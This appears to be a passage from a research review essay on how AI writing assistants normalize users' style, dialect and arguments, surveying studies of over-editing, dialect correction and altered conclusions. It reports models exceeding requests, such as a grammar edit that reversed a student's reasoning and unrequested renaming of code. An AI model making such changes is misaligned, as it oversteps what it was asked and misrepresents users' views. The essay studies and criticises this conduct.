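α may measure more than a preference for familiar text. Two answers can be equally correct while one is better organized, and well-organized prose is probably easier to predict, so some of the 0.57 may reflect real quality. The 0.57 also can't go directly into the formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

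Separate evidence indicates that preference training narrows what models write. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work that followed a model through its training and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set drew answers that all meant the same thing. But preference training isn't responsible for every habit. The same review cites researchers who traced one model's stock story, with a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency toward sameness, and that some models' output is more varied than the text they are meant to match.

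The raters' bias toward typical text is well supported, but its role in normalizing users' writing is a plausible inference. What counts as typical depends on the prompt. After two hundred lower-case sentences, a pretrained model would predict another in lower case, so a bias toward predictable text could protect the writer's style. The bias works against the writer only if a request like "get this ready to post" makes a conventional page the more predictable result. That is likely, since many before-and-after examples of editing add capitals, but the HelpSteer data can't confirm it.

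### Similar answers from different models

If many models share a usual form, switching assistants won't help a writer escape it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where responses to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's responses to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

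*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better comparison than unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other simply because both are about time. Even when responses to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the shared prompt. But neither team collected human answers, so these results don't show how much more alike models' answers are than people's.

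The critics' own data also show convergence. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. A writer who has deliberately avoided the river metaphor should perhaps be careful about asking a model for a more natural image.

Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear and mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. One of their experiments bears on preference training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that stand in for raters during training. Agreement was weaker among responses that people had rated about equally good. Part of that drop is statistical, since any correlation shrinks when the ratings hardly differ. The rest would matter for deliberate departures, because a reward model that scores one of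 two equally good versions higher will train the assistant to favor that version.

Preference training changes, at least in part, which version a model produces by default, but the model can still produce less usual ones. In the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments, one model gave the same joke about a fork in the road all five times it was asked for a joke about cars. When asked instead for several jokes along with the probability of each, it gave five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, this kind of request raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level.

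### Rewriting a whole passage

The third cause needs no taste for the usual form at all. When an assistant returns a full new version of an essay, it has to produce every word again, including the ones it doesn't mean to change. Suppose it reproduces each oddity correctly 99% of the time and the essay has 50 of them. If the lapses are independent, the chance that all 50 survive is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

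If an assistant has a 99% chance of keeping each of 50 deliberate oddities in a rewrite, independently of the others, it will lose at least one about two times in five. If the user asks for five rounds of changes and the assistant rewrites everything each time, the chance that all 50 survive falls to 0.99^250, or about 8%. To keep all 50 through a single rewrite 99% of the time, the assistant would need to keep each one about 99.98% of the time.

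Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, because a model's earlier output influences what it writes next. After writing thirty sentences in lower case, it is more likely to write the next one the same way, but after capitalizing three, it is more likely to keep capitalizing. Features that form a pattern will therefore tend to survive or disappear together. The arithmetic, which assumes independence, fits isolated oddities better, such as one strange spelling in a quoted letter or a single unusual constant.

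Current models copy ordinary prose very well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that models reproduced passages from recent research papers perfectly, though they made mistakes on shuffled paragraphs of the dummy Latin that designers use as filler. Even leading models fail in harder tests. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings built from two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

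Expectations about language can't explain that, since a random string of zeros and ones has no usual form. The researchers attribute it to the way models keep track of position. To copy the 400th item, a model could work out which item is the 400th, but it partly relies on finding where the last few items it wrote appear in the source and continuing from there. This shortcut fails when the same few items appear in many places. Consistent with this, copying got worse as the team made the strings more repetitive. If the explanation also holds for prose and code, models are most likely to miss unusual details inside passages that nearly repeat, such as a refrain that changes one word on its last appearance, or one setting that differs among ten similar blocks.

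A second study, *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), used material closer to everyday documents. It asked models to find and exactly reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, and to copy random keys. Three small models got 51.9% exactly right on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested, got 56% on contracts. Some of the failures came from stopping too early or too late, and the contract task also required a particular output format. Fine-tuning on the tasks raised the small models' average to 91.3%, so they could learn to avoid many of their errors.

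The other errors, which are more relevant here, occurred in the middle of a passage, where a model would replace the correct token with a plausible wrong one. In one random key, it changed "IPv" to "Ipv." The researchers measured the margin by which the model scored the correct token above the best alternative. The margin was wide for most tokens, and the errors clustered where it was narrow or negative.

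A deliberate oddity is very likely to be at such a point, because the usual form is a strong alternative. That would link the first cause to the third, because the model's expectations would create the weak spots and rewriting would give it a chance to lapse at each one. This is a conjecture, since the study didn't test texts with deliberate errors or unusual style.

Rewriting is easy to separate from the other causes. An assistant can return a list of replacements instead of a new page, so it doesn't have to copy the text it leaves unchanged. If a user's lower case still disappears, the assistant must have included the capitals in its list, and poor copying can't be the reason.

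### Code in another model's style

Programmers often switch between assistants, so one model regularly edits code that another wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make extra changes when code is in an unfamiliar style. The researchers collected real changes to open-source projects written in Rust. Five models each wrote versions of the original functions without seeing the developer's code, and the researchers kept only those that passed the project's tests and didn't closely resemble the original. Each model then made the developer's change to every version, including its own.

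The researchers measured the size of each edit by counting the single-character changes between the old and new code, after standardizing the layout and removing comments. For each task they set the smallest of the five models' edits to 0 and the largest to 1. These are average scores for the three clearest cases and the main exception:

| Editing model | On its own code | On other models' code |
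|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The fifth model, Olmo3 7B, made large edits everywhere. In one case it renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" without being asked. The models other than Haiku made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's code in 14 of 16 comparisons. Seven of those 14 differences were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Haiku showed no such pattern, and Zhong and colleagues don't know why.

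The extra changes were unnecessary, at least for Olmo3 7B. The team rewarded it in training for both passing the tests and keeping its edit small relative to the developer's. It then made smaller edits on code by the other four models, even on tasks it had solved both before and after training. But it also returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged and sometimes skipped a renaming that the task required. Instructing the untrained model to leave names, control flow and error handling alone was much less effective. The instruction slightly reduced its edits on code by three of the models and increased them on code by the rest.

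There is fair evidence that some models edit unfamiliar code more heavily, but the reason is less certain. The researchers suggest that a model pulls the code toward its own conventions. However, the editing models also had to write out each function in full, and a model's own code is presumably the easiest for it to predict and therefore to copy. That would produce the same gap without any pull toward the model's conventions. The sets of tasks also differed between author models, because each model wrote working versions of different functions.

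It is even harder to generalize from these results to code written by a person. All the unfamiliar code came from other language models, which may share many habits. The models never had to edit the developers' original functions, with whatever unusual choices those contained.

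## What models do to style and voice

Experiments on prose usually start from text that people wrote, so they resemble everyday editing more than the Rust experiment did. However, researchers can seldom ask the writers which features were deliberate, so they can show that a model removed a writer's contractions but usually not that the writer would want them back.

### Three hundred personal stories

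In the most detailed of these studies, van Nuenen took 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection that includes Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second asked only for a rewrite, and the third asked for an improvement that kept the author's voice and emotional tone.

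Van Nuenen measured the changes with stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Stylometry counts small habits, such as how often somebody writes "the" or uses a comma. Writers rarely plan these habits, but the habits differ enough between people to help researchers identify who wrote an anonymous text.

One narrator wrote after a breakup, "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4's improved version was "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The model removed both contractions, added a comma, and lengthened the sentence from ten words to eleven. It kept both first-person pronouns, but the extra word lowered their share of the sentence from 20% to 18%.

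Commas and word lengths come on different scales, so van Nuenen converted the changes into effect sizes. The measure, Cohen's d, is

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation expresses how much a marker varies from story to story. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The originals had about 8 commas each and the rewrites about 13, which gives a d of 1.40. If comma use follows a bell curve, the average rewrite has more commas than about 92% of the originals. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, van Nuenen divided by the variation in the changes instead, so those three values aren't strictly comparable with the others.

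These are the results for the first prompt, averaged over the three models:

| Marker | Average change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by its 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Share of function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Variety of vocabulary through the text | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Repetition of vocabulary | −19.9% | −0.91 |
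| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. The markers are not fully independent evidence, because several measure nearly the same thing. A model that replaces plain, repeated words with longer and more varied ones will probably shift the first seven rows together. The agreement between models from three companies is stronger evidence, although some models shifted the markers more than others. The average size of d was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

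The average effect was about the same whether the prompt asked for a plain rewrite (1.16) or an improvement (1.11). Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced it to 0.76, 32% less than for an improvement, but 11 of the 13 markers still moved the same way. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which GPT and Claude changed slightly in the opposite direction. The results for the request to keep the author's voice are the clearest evidence of normalization, since a user who asks only for an improvement has arguably invited changes of style.

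Van Nuenen suggests that the voice instruction may be better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. With the instruction, the increase in emotion words shrank by about 55%, while the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Contractions are a large exception. They are the most obvious thing the models removed, but with the voice instruction the models nearly stopped removing them.

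The instruction to preserve the voice didn't always stop additions either. In one story, the narrator messages an unhappy stranger and explains, "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy, including strangers." Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers," which seem to make the narrator more literary than in the original. Van Nuenen picked this passage because the change was large, so it isn't typical.

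The stories that began furthest from edited prose lost the most contractions. The effect was −1.15 for oral histories, −0.53 for Reddit posts, and close to zero for written recollections. Phrases such as "looking back" also became more common, and words such as "because" less common, even with the voice instruction.

Nobody asked the 300 narrators which features they wanted to keep. Some would surely welcome a corrected run-on sentence. Contractions such as "can't" are the norm in personal stories, so models that expanded them were replacing one convention with a more formal one. The study therefore can't show how many deliberate departures the models undid.

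Van Nuenen's study shows that the models did little to adapt to individual writers. Van Nuenen tested whether stylistic measurements could match each rewrite to its source among the 300 originals. The method succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's improved versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. If the models had mostly left each writer's habits alone, many more rewrites should have resembled their own source.

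Any revision changes a text, and van Nuenen had no human revisions for comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues did have human revisions, and found that people revising their own writing made much smaller changes than the models did, and in more varied directions.

### Less variety between writers

If a model moves everybody's style in one direction, writers may also end up sounding more alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of this by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers studied more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts.

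Rewriting by older models reduced the variation in the writing's complexity by 21% to 50%. The meaning mostly survived, at least on an automatic measure, where 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Van Nuenen found a similar narrowing with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reduced the variation between stories on 45 of 58 stylistic features.

Sourati and colleagues also tested how well computer models could infer a writer's personal characteristics from the text. Accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points after rewriting. For example, the link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened, but the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained. The drop in accuracy is modest, so rewritten text evidently still contains a good deal of information about the writer.

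These links depend on habits rather than decisions, since hardly anyone chooses their pronouns to seem outgoing. Losing them matters to a psychologist who studies language, or to a reader who knows the writer. But the loss is weak evidence of whether a model would keep a deliberate choice, such as writing an essay without capitals.

### Second-language writing

When a model edits a learner's English, some of the oddities it removes are mistakes, so a useful experiment has to separate the correction of mistakes from the model's other changes. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, using 450 learner essays, 50 from each of nine native languages. They compared the originals with three levels of editing. They masked names and places, then had GPT-4o try to guess the writer's native language at each level.

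The table follows part of one sentence, by a writer whose first language is Hindi, through the levels.

| Version | Part of one sentence | Native language guessed correctly, all essays |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "most of learners searches online method" | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by a person | "most learners search for an online method" | 85.1% |
| Model told to correct the grammar | "most learners look for online methods" | 64.9% |
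| Model told to paraphrase, keeping meaning and tone | "most turn to online methods" | 28.7% |

After human experts corrected the grammar, accuracy in identifying a writer's native language fell by less than four points. Accuracy was almost as high, at 84.2%, after an automatic system made minimal corrections. So most of the clues to a writer's native language were in features that correct English allows. The writer in the example often began with "As we know," which may reflect how South Asian schools teach essay writing.

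The drop from 85.1% to 64.9% is the most important result here. Both versions came from a request to fix the grammar, but GPT-4o-mini changed much more than the grammar required. About 26 words in every 100 differed from the human correction, which is over-editing whatever the writer intended. The drop to 28.7% is less clear evidence of a fault, since a paraphrase is supposed to change the wording.

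The experiment can't show whether the learners wanted to keep these traces, and a model can't tell from a request to correct the grammar. A minimal correction suits the learners either way.

Some of what models remove looks more like a choice than a trace of another language. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) reports that when four models polished argumentative essays by second-language writers, rhetorical questions and pronouns that address or include the reader became far rarer in all four models' versions. A student who writes a rhetorical question probably knows how to write a statement instead. A teacher might still advise removing the question from an academic essay, but the student should decide.

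### Dialect and regional English

A speaker of African American English who writes "ain't nobody" is following the rules of a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models continue such text in the same dialect. The researchers collected about 17,500 tweets and had a Gemini model translate each into standard American English. They split each tweet into an opening and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes," for instance, a model could prefer "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room."

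All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave continuations in standard English a higher average probability than those in dialect, even after an opening in dialect. The preference was strongest for sentences with certain syntactic features, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody." Part of the gap may come from the method, because a model wrote the standard versions, and text from a model tends to be more predictable than a person's tweet.

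In a second test, the models were asked directly which continuation was better. Most still chose the standard one after an opening in dialect. Phi-4 chose it 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time. Gemma-3's result may not be stable, because the model chose the dialect only 42.9% of the time on another set of pairs from the same collection.

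The researchers reduced this preference without retraining the models. When they adjusted the models' internal activity toward the dialect, the models chose the matching continuation 18 to 24 points more often. Three native speakers judged the adjusted models' own continuations the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases, and the unadjusted models' in 10%. So the preference for standard English is at least partly a default, and doesn't just reflect an inability to write the dialect.

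These tests involve continuing text, so they matter more for a user who asks for another paragraph than for one who asks for an edit. A model that continues a tweet in standard English might still leave the dialect alone when it edits. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and other work in which they wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. An assistant can't satisfy both wishes with a single rule for all dialect speakers.

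For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) compiled 108 expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and asked five small open models to make emails, posts and news articles "more professional & grammatically correct." The models removed 71.5% of the politeness expressions, such as "kindly" and "respected sir," compared with 37.1% of regional vocabulary. In Indian English, "kindly" can express respect for somebody senior, which the usual replacement, "please," does not.

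Those rates need some caution because the paper reports that the models removed 53% of the expressions overall, but gives an average loss per text of only 11.6% for the same prompt. The average reportedly excludes texts with no regional expressions, so those texts don't explain the difference. The comparison between kinds of expression is probably more reliable than either figure. A prompt asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%, so most of the loss remained. Qwen3-8B lost the fewest expressions but changed the original meaning the most, so a low loss rate alone doesn't show that an edit is good.

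Asking a model to write in a particular variety of English may not work well either. A contributor to *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) reports that AI can't keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. Another scholar asked for a Nigerian English version and got Nigerian Pidgin, which is quite different from the standard English that educated Nigerians write. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) relays a similar complaint that ChatGPT slips from British into American English. These are personal experiences and not measurements, but the Nigerian case shows that a model can also exaggerate a variety until its own speakers wouldn't recognize the writing as theirs, an error that counting lost expressions would miss.

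Autocomplete suggestions can affect regional writing before there is a draft to edit. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some wrote without AI, and others received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The most frequent suggestions for the food and festival tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

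The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Similarity also rose within each country, but by less. The score can't show which group moved toward the other, and it is higher when two people write about the same topic, such as pizza, even if their styles differ. The suggestions themselves make a drift toward Western content likely. Indian participants also seem to have found them a poorer fit, since they modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans.

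This experiment is less relevant to deliberate departures than the others, because an Indian writer who accepts a suggestion about Christmas hasn't lost anything they had already written. They may have meant to write about Diwali, or not yet decided. If they hadn't decided, the suggestion influenced their choice but didn't override a decision they had already made.

### Putting one's own style back

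These effects may matter little if people can repair a model's text themselves. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, with 81 people who worked on texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from an OpenAI model and edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers compared the styles using a program trained to place texts by the same author close together.

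Editing moved the texts toward the participants' own styles (effect size 0.55) and away from the model's (0.41). Each person's edits moved the text more toward their own writing than toward other people's, so the participants were doing more than making the drafts sound generally human. Even so, the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own.

The participants didn't notice this gap. They rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. The program may have measured features that people don't care about, and it had only two texts by each person to work from, written for different tasks. Or people may lose track of their own style once they have a fluent draft in front of them. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

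Unlike in the other studies, the writers here made the changes themselves, which revealed some of their preferences. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable," and another changed "assistance" to "help." Some switched to British spelling. Others added lines that an editor might call clichés, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives," so a model that removed every cliché would have gone against their wishes.

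Many edits introduced unusual punctuation or possible typos. Baumler and colleagues couldn't tell which were mistakes, but they found that these edits made the texts more like the participant's own writing specifically. If a writer then asks an assistant for a final proofread, the features it is most likely to correct may be the ones the writer just put back.

### Users who want polish

After the experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a model's draft in future than write alone. This supports a reasonable reply to all these studies, that many people want polish and a model that supplies it is working as it should.

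The best evidence for that reply comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,939 writers. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points, or a number showing how far they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time.

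Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version just to save effort. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. The polish also helped writers in a later experiment, where readers could entrust some of a 20-pence stake to a paragraph's author and gave AI-assisted writers about 1.6 pence more.

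However, readers also formed a different picture of the writer. More than 10,000 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. When writers used AI, they seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. The odds that readers took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. These differences shrank but didn't disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph.

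Writers welcomed only some of these changes. Asked how acceptable each effect would be, they gave seeming clearer an average of 80.8 out of 100, but having their political views seem more extreme only 35.0. The AI versions had both effects, so a writer who prefers the whole paragraph may still object to some of the changes.

Röttger and colleagues warned writers about such effects, but the warnings didn't change how often writers edited the text or how often they preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference. That conclusion may be premature, because the warnings described what AI tends to do without marking what it had changed in the paragraph on the screen, so a writer could believe the warning and still miss the change.

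The experiment also tested two ways to reduce AI's effect on how extreme writers seemed. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. The second method generated several drafts and used programs trained on readers' ratings to choose the one predicted to distort least. This cut the effect by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because these drafts also made them seem less clear and confident. This is evidence that fidelity and polish can conflict, but it applies less to editing, because the models worked from bullet points and had no finished paragraph to preserve.

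The reply is right about users who have no opinion on their commas, since a model does no harm by adding some if they like the result. But the reply doesn't cover the writer of the essay on debt, who might prefer a version with "their" spelled correctly and a smoother second paragraph, and still want every letter in lower case. In such cases, a model can often polish the text and still preserve the writer's choices. The human correctors of the learner essays fixed the grammar and left most of each writer's habits in place.

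## What models do to a user's argument

Polishing a text can change what it claims as well as how it sounds. An assistant's edits to an argument fall into four kinds, and a study that looks for one kind can easily miss the others. The table illustrates each kind with the essay on debt, which argues that friends should never fully settle what they owe one another.

| Edit | What happens to the argument | Example |
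|---|---|---|
| Fixing the wording | The claim stays exactly the same | "thier" becomes "their" |
| Strengthening | The same claim gets better support | A new paragraph answers the objection that unpaid debts breed resentment |
| Hedging | The claim gets weaker, but still follows from the original | "Friends need not always settle up" |
| Replacing the conclusion | The writer could believe the original and reject the new claim | "Friends should agree on whatever works for them" |

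By this test, deleting a "perhaps" is a small replacement, since a person can think a claim is perhaps true without believing it. The deletion leaves the writer with a bolder claim and no extra support, though it is easy to mistake for strengthening the argument.

Hedging damages an unusual thesis more than a common one. If an assistant softens "never fully settle" far enough, the thesis becomes something nearly everybody already believes.

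### More neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether using a model changes writers' conclusions by asking 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. Of the 55, 12 refused to let it write any of the essay, 16 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice, and 27 had it generate much of the text.

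GPT-4o then judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. If 30 in every 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would have been.

The experiment can't show that the model caused the whole difference. Access to the model was assigned at random, but the participants who had it chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money has less reason to write the essay themselves and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without it would have avoided this problem, though the light users would have diluted any effect. The questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI but not about money and happiness, so there is no record of what the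 heavy users thought about the topic before they started.

In one transcript, the model may have supplied the opinion that the user later asked it to argue for. The user began by asking for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less to happiness once basic needs are met. The user then asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The model followed its instructions, and the finished essay appears in the paper as an example of a neutral one.

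Light users wrote essays much like those written without help, although the model could still soften their claims. One user pasted in a draft saying that, in one sense, "money is not needed for happiness." The model suggested "not strictly necessary," and the user's final essay included that phrase.

### Satisfied without their own voice

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote unaided rated theirs. Yet the two groups reported about the same satisfaction with the result and about as much struggle, so an easier task doesn't explain the heavy users' satisfaction. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences" on their project page.

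This may not be much of a paradox, because the participants received eight dollars to answer a question somebody else chose, and a person can be content with a finished task without caring whether it sounds like them. The writer of the essay on debt chose the subject and will post the result under their own name, so a loss of voice would probably matter more to them. With only 27 heavy users, the study could also have missed a modest drop in satisfaction.

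People also don't always notice the loss of voice. In a study by Baumler and colleagues, participants who edited a model's drafts felt that the results represented them, but their edited drafts were closer in style to other participants' edited drafts than to their own unaided writing. Users can therefore report high satisfaction after losing their voice, whether or not they notice the loss, so developers can't use satisfaction scores to determine whether a model kept the writer's argument.

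### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

The heavy users may have had no argument of their own to lose, so the second part of the study started from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and the comments to three small commercial models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They also gave the models the drafts without the comments.

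The five kinds of request were a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion based on the first paragraph, and an expansion. The last two ask for new material, so they reveal little about editing.

The researchers measured changes in meaning with sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers reduced the lists to two dimensions, plotted each text as a point, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into an area that contained no student's essay.

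The size of the shift depended heavily on the request. Measured with one embedding program, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, while their "minimal" edits moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. On a separate measure of change in the mix of words, Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, and all three models' "minimal" edits averaged at least 0.57. But the prompt for a "minimal" edit was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That prompt doesn't mention minimal changes, so these results can't show that models ignore a request for them.

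The grammar edits are better evidence, although expert comments complicate the results. Another embedding program measured a shift in the essays of only 0.010 to 0.013 when the models saw no expert comments. With the comments, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Some of the extra change may have come from following the comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording and so conflicted with the request to fix the grammar.

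### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

The researchers printed examples to show what happened to claims, which distances on a map can't show. In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku swapped the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars and dropped the student's "perhaps." The student doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but the edited reason supports adopting the cars, even though the conclusion is still that America isn't ready for them.

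The model also turned the student's doubt about whether the cars are worth having into a complaint about timing. The student's first sentence had warned that adding the cars slowly would cause "lingering tension." The model added that the tension would last until production costs fell, and that America would stay unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages."

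The student's two sentences had no grammatical errors, so none of these changes was a correction. The most serious change, swapping benefits and drawbacks, might barely alter the essay's embedding, because the topic and most of the words stay the same. But a new paragraph supporting the student's view could alter the embedding a lot without changing the essay's conclusion.

The appendix prints several essays in full, so readers can follow one conclusion through different editing requests. In one example, GPT-5-mini edited an essay by a student who thought self-driving cars were dangerous and expensive.

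| Version | Closing judgment | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Student's draft | They "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | |
| Student's own revision | The same sentence | Strengthening, with a new example about hackers |
| Grammar edit | They are "likely" to be more of a hindrance, "in the near term" | Hedging |
| "Minimal" edit | They present "serious trade-offs" and offer "real benefits for certain groups" | Replacing the conclusion |
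| General revision | Their risks "outweigh the advantages" | Strengthening, though limited to "current and foreseeable" risks |

The grammar edit also added new reasons, such as AI's difficulty with bad weather and sudden obstacles. The "minimal" edit kept the advice against rushing to replace ordinary cars but dropped the claim that self-driving cars would do more harm than good.

A second essay shows that a changed thesis isn't always a fault. In the draft, the student began with a friend's car accident, weighed both sides and ended up "wary" of self-driving cars. The student's own revision argued firmly that society should not popularize them. GPT-5-mini's general revision also took a firm position, but had the student "support the continued development and careful integration" of the technology. The draft left room for both positions, and only the student could decide between them.

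These examples show that a model's edits sometimes change a conclusion, but not how often. The researchers picked the essays to represent different kinds of student writing and didn't count how many edits changed a conclusion. GPT-5-mini made all the edits to these two essays, and it also tended to change drafts more than the other models did.

### Different grounds for the same conclusion

A model can change the support for an argument without changing its conclusion. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing unaided were more likely to argue from personal experience. The student essays edited by models also contained more analytical language and, less expectedly, more emotional language, both positive and negative.

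The essay on debt draws its force from the ride to the airport, though statistics may well make an argument more convincing. If an assistant replaces the ride with a survey of households, the writer has to defend evidence they never looked for.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models and people judged papers on different grounds in academic peer review. They compared about 9,000 reviews that people wrote with about 9,000 that models wrote, on the same papers from a machine learning conference. The models' reviews mentioned reproducibility more often and clarity less often, and gave slightly higher scores (4.43 on average, against 4.13). This is weaker evidence about editing, because the models were not revising human drafts.

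### Certainty and the reader

Writers also signal how sure they are of their claims. Linguists call words such as "perhaps" hedges and words such as "undoubtedly" boosters. *The Cost of Perfect English*, which found that polishing second-language essays made direct address to the reader much rarer, also counted hedges and boosters. Chinese university students wrote its 106 essays, arguing about part-time jobs and smoking bans. The table gives the average number of each feature per 1,000 words.

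| Feature | Students | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen-2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.97 | 7.88 | 3.98 | 8.68 | 6.50 |
| Boosters | 9.26 | 7.21 | 4.91 | 8.59 | 7.36 |
| Pronouns such as "we" and "you" | 17.16 | 1.92 | 4.55 | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Rhetorical questions | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

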